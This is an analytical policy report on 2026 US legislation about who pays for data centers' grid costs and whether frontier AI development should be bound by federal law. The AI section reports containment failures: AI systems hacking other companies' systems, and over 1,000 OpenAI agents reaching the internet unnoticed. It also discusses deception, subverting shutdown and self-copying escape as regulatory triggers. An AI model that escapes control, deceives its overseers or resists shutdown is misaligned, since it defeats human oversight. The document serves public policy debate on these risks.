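The pledge leaves open whether to count the added cost of the new plant or line or an average across the whole system. The word "incremental" in the standard means the added cost. Because the standard is about upgrades, it would not obviously cover a data center's effect on market prices.

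The pledge includes no financial assurance, which is money or a guarantee that the customer provides in advance. If a company posted a $300 million bank guarantee for a substation and lines, then canceled its data center after the utility had spent $120 million, the utility could collect the $120 million from the bank instead of from its other customers.

The standard would apply to customers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more at one site or campus. A 90-megawatt data center would not be covered, and two of them a few miles apart might not be either, even if together they required a new power plant. States could set a lower threshold. Virginia's special rates start at 25 megawatts.

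Evans and Castor's original bill covered any non-residential customer above the threshold. Before the committee vote, the committee's leaders narrowed it to facilities that use their energy mainly for data storage and computing. The change reversed the lobbying, as Davidson described in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, had backed the original but complained that the new version would expose households to costs from other growing industries. The American Iron and Steel Institute, which had objected to the original, endorsed the new version, as did the Industrial Energy Consumers of America. Microsoft and Google had endorsed the original, and by July 22 neither had publicly changed its position.

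The coalition had the better argument on principle. The steel institute's president said the change would let steelmakers keep investing and creating jobs, which is a reason to favor steelmakers but not evidence that their substations cost other customers less. The stakes were fairly small, however, because a state could still write a broader rule than the federal standard. The industry was not against all legislation, since the coalition and two of the largest signatories supported the original bill, but it may have found this bill easy to support because it would require so little.

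### What a must-consider standard requires

The Ratepayer Protection Act would create a must-consider standard for large loads, a federal standard that state regulators must examine but may decline to adopt. PURPA already contains several such standards. Each state commission would have to start a proceeding within one year of enactment and finish it within two. PURPA calls for a public hearing and a written decision based on the evidence, so utilities, data center companies and consumer advocates could argue their case. The commission could then adopt the standard, adopt a weaker version or reject it.

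A commission that held a careful hearing and decided its existing rates were good enough would have complied fully. Data centers in that state would owe no more than before, and a household that objected would have no claim under the federal standard the commission had rejected.

Evans described the bill in two ways that are hard to reconcile. "This legislation codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge," he said at the committee meeting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). He also said that it "does not impose a federal mandate." The second description is more accurate. In the pledge, companies promise to pay, whereas the bill would only require state commissions to consider the issue. Guthrie overstated the bill's effect when he claimed it would "ensure that data centers pay their own way."

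The bill could still have some effect. It would make states consider the question even where no utility or commission had raised it, and a commission that said no would have to do so publicly. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, called the bill a useful expression of support for what states and localities were already doing but expected limited direct change, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" a shift already under way as more states adopt large-load tariffs, Howland reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026).

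### From a 417–3 vote to a stalled bill

The committee approved the bill 52–0 on July 21, and the House passed it 417–3 on September 16 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez voted no. The margin shows that almost nobody in the House wanted to oppose protecting ratepayers seven weeks before an election. It is weaker evidence that members agreed data centers should have to pay, because they could vote for the bill without imposing that requirement on anyone. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the bill and had also expressed support for a national moratorium on data centers.

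In the Senate, where Husted had introduced a companion bill, Democrats objected mainly to the lack of a mandate. On September 17 Husted asked to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected and offered his own bill to make hyperscalers and other large customers pay for the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected to Heinrich's bill, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

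On September 30 a motion to take up the House bill received 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted for it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless," while John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win in an election year, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Both may well have been right, since Schumer's description fits the text and a weak bill that helped Husted in a close race was easy for Democrats to block.

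That vote left H.R. 9340 stalled. Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Husted had told senators that the bill was the only available way to lower electricity prices. Less than two months later, the Senate passed a different bill with binding transmission charges.

### Proposals with more force

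Other members of Congress proposed measures that would have reached the companies more directly.

| Proposal | What it would do | When data centers would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act (Evans and Castor) | Make states consider a full-cost standard | Only where a state adopts it |
| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act (Schiff) | Set terms like the pledge's for priority grid connection | When they want the priority connection |
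| Heinrich's summer bill | Make large customers finance the grid infrastructure they need | Whenever they need that infrastructure |
| Protecting Ratepayers Act (Donalds) | Take data centers off the grid and the public water system | They would supply themselves |
| BAAJA | Raise data centers' transmission charges | When they use the transmission system |

The mechanism in Senator Adam Schiff's bill is appealing because data center companies badly want faster connection to the grid. A company could refuse the terms, but it would wait longer for power. This keeps some of the flexibility that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance values and gives companies a reason to comply that doesn't depend on their reputation. The bill would do less in places with plenty of spare grid capacity, where priority matters little.

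The *Protecting Ratepayers Act* (Donalds, 2026) went much further. Proposed by Representative Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican who was running for governor, it would require data centers with a demand of 5 megawatts or more to get all their power from sources separate from the grid and all their water from outside the public system. It would apply to both existing and new data centers 180 days after enactment. Few existing centers could build a complete power supply in that time, so many would presumably have to shut down.

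Donalds's bill would also give Trump's proclamation on the pledge "the full force and effect of law." This would probably do little to make the pledge binding, because the proclamation contains no orders to enforce and the bill sets no penalties. A court might try to enforce the proclamation's "guarantee" on household costs, but it would have to decide for itself what the guarantee covers and who could sue.

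The two halves of the bill also fit together badly. The pledge's commitments on grid upgrades, utility rates and backup power would barely apply to a data center with no grid connection. Unless companies still owed payments under their contracts, their existing data centers would stop contributing to the fixed costs of equipment that utilities had already built for them, and the remaining customers would have to pay the difference.

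In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez unveiled the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause new and upgraded AI data centers above certain electricity loads until Congress passes laws in three areas. One set of laws would limit data center construction, including by ensuring that data centers don't raise utility costs. The others would cover federal review of AI products before release and the distribution of AI's economic gains. The bill gives companies a strong reason to accept regulation, but it would also keep a company that pays all its power costs from building until Congress settles issues unrelated to electricity.

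### The bill on Trump's desk

Heinrich got part of what he wanted through BAAJA, a bill he negotiated with fellow Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse and Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. Most of the bill is about faster permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. It also contains the most significant rule on data center power costs that Congress has passed since companies signed the pledge.

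The BAAJA bill would require utilities to charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to lower what other customers pay for it, according to Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, a paper from the consulting firm Grid Strategies. They estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under current policy. Utilities would also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, which should make cost shifting easier to study.

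The effect on a household's bill would be modest. Edwards says the estimate covers the next decade, so the additional money comes to about $3.5 billion a year. Split equally among roughly 130 million American households, that would be about $27 a year each. The actual figure would be lower because businesses would get part of the reduction, and it also depends on how many data centers companies build.

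The mandate's reach beyond transmission is less certain. Edwards says the bill directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity as well as the grid upgrades they need. Goggin and colleagues say the higher transmission charges are mandatory, but describe the bill's "Ratepayer Protection Floor" as additional policies that states could choose to adopt. Their account fits better with the usual division of authority, in which FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power while states set retail rates. If they are right, state commissions would still largely decide who pays for the power plants that utilities build for data centers.

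The votes on BAAJA are a poor measure of support for charging data centers because critics objected mainly to the bill's permitting provisions. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, and the House agreed 249–176, with 165 Democrats against, according to Incumbent's *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026). Environmental groups said the bill would weaken environmental law and help companies build gas plants for data centers, as ABC News reported in *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Castor voted yes, but Senator Josh Hawley, who had introduced his own data center rate bill in February, was one of two Republican senators to vote no.

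Trump urged the Senate to pass the bill, although he said on November 9 that he would not approve wind turbines, which the bill would help, according to ABC News' *Senate advances sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections* (2026). In *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026), the White House welcomed the bill's final passage, so he seems likely to sign it. If he does, data centers will owe the higher transmission charges once federal regulators put the new rules into effect, whether or not their owners signed the pledge.

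## Whether frontier AI development should be bound by federal law

A day after the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act in September, Saxena (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Electricity rates were an easier subject because Congress could leave the decisions to state commissions. Members who want to regulate frontier AI have to decide what to regulate and how far to go.

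Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants development to continue under binding rules, and so do the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. President Trump and his advisers oppose new mandatory rules for AI developers. People's views don't closely follow their party or industry, since several heads of AI companies want Congress to restrain them and some Democrats oppose a halt.

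### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the fullest version of what Representative Ansari demanded after the election. Its sponsors announced it on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

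The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing a model and would need its final approval before releasing one to the public. The department would also monitor models throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The government treats new drugs in roughly this way, barring companies from selling them until a regulator has reviewed the evidence, but American software companies have never worked under a similar system.

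People who violate or evade the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," a term that usually means forced dissolution.

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make their technology more powerful when their leaders acknowledge that they do not fully understand it. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office cites recent failures as support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI hacked into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

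These incidents are good evidence that leading developers cannot reliably contain the models they already have. They are less direct evidence for a pause, because a pause on building better models would not have contained the existing ones. The argument from these incidents to a pause relies on the prediction that containment will get harder as models become more capable. If that is right, and a serious enough failure could not be reversed, waiting for a disaster before acting would be bad policy. Someone who accepts both claims has a strong reason to support the bill, even if its details need work.

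The bill also responds to voluntary promises by AI companies. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said in some form that they would stop or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Casar said that commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry." That is true of industries whose products can kill many people at once, such as aviation and nuclear power, though it is slightly overstated as a general claim, since the government was then relying on such commitments for data center power.

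### What counts as superintelligence

The bill defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

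The definition based on human performance is probably too broad, because it does not specify which humans count. If a regulator tested a current frontier model on translation, programming, tax questions, exam essays and summaries of long contracts, the model would probably match or beat an average adult on most of these tasks, and five kinds of office work are arguably a broad range. The model would do worse than the best specialist in each field, though by a shrinking margin. Amodei himself writes that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain." On a literal reading, the ban could already apply to products that millions of people use at work, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of those products.

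The sponsors do not seem to intend this. Their September announcement described systems that "surpass human intelligence," which is a higher standard than matching it, and Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI makes little sense if the ban covers existing chatbots. But a prosecutor or a court would start from the statute's wording. Developers would need to know in advance which models were illegal, because they could face a 20-year sentence.

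The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The weapons criterion is fairly clear, and developers already run tests of this kind. The deception criterion is less clear, because it could cover both a model that bluffs at poker and one that hides its actions from the engineers who monitor it, and only the second is a plausible warning of superintelligence.

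Congress could fix much of this by naming the comparison group, for instance by specifying that a system must outperform leading experts across most fields to meet the definition, and by directing the department to publish the tests. But under a narrower definition, the ban would apply only when a system was already very close to what the sponsors fear. The pause is partly meant to address that problem by stopping work on advanced models before anyone has to decide whether a particular one meets the definition.

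Other supporters of restrictions have chosen narrower targets. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The bill would target the process of AI improving AI rather than a level of intelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach." He had earlier called for Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal on AI.

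### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

On November 30, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thought it could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he was convinced that developers need to slow down enough to steer.

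Amodei and Sanders's real disagreement is over the last of the three reasons. Sanders treats the industry's limited understanding of its own models as proof that nobody can build the next ones safely now. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully companies train, test and secure their models, so safety work can catch up if companies give it time. Neither can show that he is right until someone builds the systems in question.

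Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology commentator's account of the essay, summarizes what Amodei wants Congress to require of companies at or near the frontier:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as disclosure of serious incidents
- testing by the government or by licensed outside firms, backed by a power to block both releases and internal training
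- outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors
- a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
- capability thresholds that block the training or release of models without matching gains in safety and security

Amodei had asked for part of this in June, when he argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The waiting period is the main addition, and Parekh thinks no other head of a leading AI company had proposed one.

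The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. How much that would slow a company depends on how much its new model speeds up research. Suppose a company would need four months to build its next model if it used its newest one from the start, and the newest model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the older one did. With a 90-day wait, the company would spend three months at the old speed and two more at the new speed, for a total of five months instead of four. If the newest model made research five times as fast, the same wait would add about 2.4 months. The rule would have little effect while AI contributes modestly to research and a much larger effect once AI does most of it, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

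The rule would be hard to enforce from outside because it concerns what a company does with an unreleased model. A regulator would need someone inside the company, which is one reason the embedded evaluators matter to the rest of the plan. The regulator would also have to decide which models are "significantly more capable" and which research makes models stronger. Anthropic's version of the wait lets a new model do safety and security work from the first day. That is sensible, but a better method for finding a model's mistakes may improve both its safety and its performance.

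Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would delay the next model by about five days in the example with research 1.5 times as fast. Competition probably explains why the wait is 14 days rather than 60 to 90, since a company that waits falls behind its American rivals unless the law makes them wait too. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until January at the earliest. According to Parekh, Amodei said that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

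Amodei's plan is closer to a pause than his rejection of one suggests. If safety methods fell behind, the capability thresholds would block the next model until those methods caught up. The main difference is that the Sanders-Casar bill stops advanced development by default until a regulator has set the conditions for resuming it, while Amodei's plan lets development continue until a model reaches a threshold that its developer has not qualified to cross.

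Accounts of the response differ. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which draws on an Axios report, described same-day calls for rules from leaders of all four companies, including OpenAI's call for developers to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company can favor regulation without endorsing a competitor's proposal.

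### The FRONTIER Act

Amodei's essay is an outline, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages of legislative text. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Larger companies have greater duties.

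| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
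| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework would pass. The continuing assessment, which only the largest developers would face, requires a licensed organization to judge whether the framework is good enough.

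Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion to the public and an assessor puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the assessor puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such small probabilities well, and two honest assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. The standard at least requires assessors to state a judgment that companies now make privately.

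The threshold based on computing power is easier to apply than the Sanders-Casar definition, because engineers can count operations, while the meaning of "human cognitive performance" is open to dispute. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The bill requires regulators to take such gains into account but allows them only to raise the threshold. A dangerous model that needed just under 10²⁶ operations to train would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

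The revenue tests create another gap. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would not be a large frontier developer. It would have to produce a report when it released the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. This would extend relief from paperwork, which might suit small companies, to one with $5 billion to spend.

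### Emergency orders and state laws

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would not need permission to train or release a model. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Ordinary violations of the reporting and audit rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

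The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

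In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft with a similar limit on government action, and that critics accused it of letting technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. A limit of 50 sets when the government can use an extraordinary power. Ordinary criminal and liability law would still apply to a model that killed one person, so the critics misread what the threshold does. A better objection is that waiting until harm is "imminent" may be too late, because an order to the developer will not bring back a model that has already copied itself to computers the developer does not control.

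The emergency powers would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other authority to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to challenge any such order issued under another authority. Companies therefore have something to gain from the bill, as does anyone who worries that a president might use safety as a pretext for punishing a company.

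The bill's treatment of states is more divisive. The bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and the reporting of safety incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce laws that apply to everyone. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and then sue over violations of the federal rules. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a single national standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations."

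Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have displaced state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill has no expiration date. Amodei instead wants federal law to set minimum rules that states can add to. His version is safer if Congress writes weak rules or fails to update them, but the sponsors' version is simpler for companies and may be necessary to win Republican votes.

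The bill's delays also weaken it. If a president signed it on July 1, 2027, large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and hire their first auditors. The continuing assessments would start up to a year after the government licensed the first organization to carry them out, so perhaps in 2029. The emergency powers, the duty to publish a report with each new model and the limits on state laws have no such delay, so states could lose the power to require audits a year before the federal audits began. In its own June framework, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "the discipline of evaluating and governing" frontier AI is young, which supports taking time to write the rules. But companies could release several generations of models before the FRONTIER Act's main duties took effect.

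### The administration's case against new rules

The argument over a slowdown became public on September 12, when Amodei published the first part of his essay. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Trump rejected the call, and according to Parekh, Washington "called it a hoax."

Trump's main argument is about competition with China. In September he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot," and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage, a pause by the leading country alone could be disastrous.

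This is a serious objection to the Sanders-Casar bill. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The pause would last until Congress had created a cabinet department, the Senate had confirmed its head and the department had written its first rules, which could easily take longer than that. The bill directs the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the pause at home would begin whether or not China agreed.

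The objection is much weaker against audits, incident reports or a 60-day wait, because none of these would use up a six-month lead. It is also weaker if the United States is far ahead, as Trump says, because the country then has time for some caution. The objection also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, and if Sanders is right that nobody can, winning the race would not help the winner.

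David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing that would ruin a new competitor, so a leading company may welcome rules that look burdensome. Amodei has a financial interest in what Congress decides, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of his plan. Early trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have feared the proposals much.

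The usual charge that regulation protects established companies from start-ups doesn't fit these proposals well. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so neither would much hinder an ordinary start-up. A more careful version of the charge is that slowing frontier development would preserve the current ranking of the leading companies. If they all have to wait, a company in fifth place has less chance to catch up by moving faster. Congress could reduce that risk, but not remove it, by having people with no stake in the industry set the thresholds.

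Sacks also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, a question Bolt (2026) reported approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The question is fair, and Anthropic has since shown that a company can slow itself down, at least a little. But its 14-day wait also shows the limits of acting alone, and a company that believes everyone should wait 60 days has a good reason to want a law. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks holds that safety is the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI "is becoming a panic."

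He went further in an interview covered in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the September debate. Even if that were true, it would be an argument about motives, and the containment failures that Sanders cites happened regardless of why Coxon resigned.

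The administration supports some safety measures despite its hostility to regulation. Amodei applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration seems more willing to encourage such steps than to require them, as with the ratepayer pledge. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump's policy as accelerationist and his alliance with Silicon Valley as remarkably durable.

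Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, opposes a halt, as do some Republicans. A Democrat can oppose a halt and support mandatory audits without contradiction, because the two would impose very different burdens.

### The White House blueprint of March 2026

In March, the month of the first pledge signing, the White House published a legislative blueprint. It asked Congress to codify the promises companies had made on power costs in the ratepayer pledge, but on AI development it asked Congress to bar states from regulating the companies.

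There is a reasonable case for leaving data centers' power costs to the states but regulating frontier AI federally. A data center draws power from a particular grid, and its neighbors pay if the utility divides the costs badly, so it makes sense for a state commission to decide how to divide them. But a company trains a model in one place and sells it in all 50 states. If California required one kind of safety test and New York another, the company would have to satisfy both, and the stricter state would in effect set policy for the country.

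But this argument supports having one national rule rather than none. Barring states from regulating is easier to defend when Congress replaces their laws, as the FRONTIER Act would. The Act would also displace less state law than the blueprint, since it covers disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk rather than AI development as a whole. A state could arguably still ban a dangerous kind of training under the FRONTIER Act, but not under the blueprint.

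### What polls on AI rules measure

Americans generally favor regulation in polls, though the results depend on the alternative offered. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with AI and national security, asked Americans to choose between two priorities. While 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. The question usefully included a tradeoff, but it combined AI safety with data security, so a person worried mainly about stolen passwords would probably have chosen the first answer too.

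The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, sponsored a survey the same year. It found that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. These two groups would want different laws. Something like Amodei's thresholds could satisfy people who want proof of safety first, while people who never want superhuman AI would need the Sanders-Casar ban. The survey's wording deserves a close reading because of the sponsor's views, though those views don't justify dismissing the result.

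Both surveys came before the incidents and arguments of 2026, which may well have strengthened support for rules. Neither included a question about whether people would accept a pause if China kept going, which is the choice Trump says the country faces.

### Prospects in the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will have to be reintroduced when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and can decide which bills get a vote.

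House Democratic leaders have not put AI first. Four days after the election, ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) described their early priorities as healthcare and ending the Iran war, although Ansari called for action on "day 1." By mid-November, NPR's *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reported that AI regulation would be a big priority for the new Congress and would face stiff opposition from the administration. An early December headline, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), also suggests that AI is a priority for Democrats. Leaders could well begin with healthcare and take up AI later in the year.

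Even if Democrats agreed on the priority, they would still have to agree on a bill. Ansari, Sanders and Casar want a pause, Khanna wants to stop self-improving AI, Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Liccardo opposes a halt. A bill that imposed a pause would probably lose some Democrats who, like Liccardo, oppose a halt, and it would attract few Republicans.

Some Republicans do want to pass AI legislation. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders that same month for a vote on their own AI bill. A party that controls the congressional schedule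 can hold the vote that such a bill's sponsors could not get in 2026.

Getting enough Senate votes would still be difficult. On November 7, ABC News reported that Democrats had 54 Senate seats and Republicans had 44, with two races undecided. Winning both would give Democrats 56 votes, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 required to end debate on most bills, and 11 to reach the 67 required to override a veto if every senator voted.

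Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, so he is very unlikely to sign a ban on it. In practice, a ban or a general pause would have to wait for a different president or for an event that changed many Republican minds. Democrats can take some steps without Trump, such as holding hearings and subpoenaing company executives to testify, as Casar and Ansari had asked the Republican speaker to do.

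The FRONTIER Act has better prospects because it would partly meet the White House's request to stop states from regulating AI development, in return for audits, incident reports and emergency powers. Congress has just passed a similar bargain on energy, which combined faster permits with higher transmission charges for data centers. But Democrats would be giving up the authority of states, including states where their party has just won the governorship, and Trump, who considers the danger a hoax, may not think he needs to offer much in exchange.

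## Who pays for the power that data centers use

A data center can raise other people's bills in three ways:

- A utility builds lines or substations for the data center and spreads the cost across all its customers.
- A utility builds a power plant or other equipment for a data center that never opens, or that closes early.
- The data center's demand raises the market price of power for everyone in the region.

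The pledge deals fairly directly with grid upgrades and idle equipment but does much less about market prices, where the evidence of harm to households is strongest. Most of that evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, from Virginia to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C.

### Grid upgrades and shared lines

Customers in seven PJM states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades to serve data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to Draves. Data centers are among those customers, so households and other businesses do not pay the whole amount. The Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, points out that large data centers connect to high-voltage transmission lines and rarely affect the cost of local distribution.

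A company can fairly easily pay for a substation that only its own data center uses. The cost of a shared line is harder to assign, the R Street Institute argues, because one line can benefit thousands or even millions of customers. About two decades ago, regulators stopped charging the whole cost of a large project to the customer who made it necessary. FERC now wants customers to pay amounts "roughly commensurate" with the benefits they receive.

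Suppose a data center prompts a utility to build a $600 million regional line and gets 30% of the benefit. Its share under FERC's standard is $180 million. But FERC's rules treat utilities as the customers, so they assign that amount to the local utility. For the data center to pay, a state commission then has to charge it that amount. If the commission instead spreads the cost across all the utility's customers, households pay part of it even though the federal calculation was right.

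This explains why a company needs regulators' help to keep the promise. But a company that never asks for that help has little excuse, because a signatory could propose the second division and a commission can make it.

The institute also blames costs that have little to do with AI. Transmission costs have tripled over two decades, and the institute says more than 90% of transmission projects are local ones that utilities propose themselves, with little oversight and no competition. If that is right, better planning could save households more than dividing data centers' costs perfectly would.

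### Data centers with their own power plants

A company can avoid some grid upgrades by building a power plant beside its data center, but this can leave other customers with more of the grid's fixed costs. Where utilities charge for transmission based on how much grid power a customer uses at peak times, a data center with its own plant pays very little, even if it relies on the grid whenever the plant breaks down.

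For example, if a transmission system costs $1 billion a year and serves 10,000 megawatts of peak demand, the share for a 500-megawatt data center on that system is $50 million a year. If the data center generates all its own power and subtracts that from its demand, it pays nothing and other customers pay the $50 million. Paying nothing would be fair if the data center had no grid connection, but if it keeps one as a backup, the lines must be able to carry 500 megawatts to it if its own plant fails.

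PJM's rules had let customers subtract unlimited demand in this way, according to National Law Review. FERC has since accepted a 50-megawatt threshold, which excludes on-site backup power. That should limit the problem at the largest sites in PJM, but not elsewhere. In Texas, for instance, Oracle has hired a supplier to provide 2.3 gigawatts of on-site gas generation, Power Magazine reported.

### Equipment for demand that never arrives

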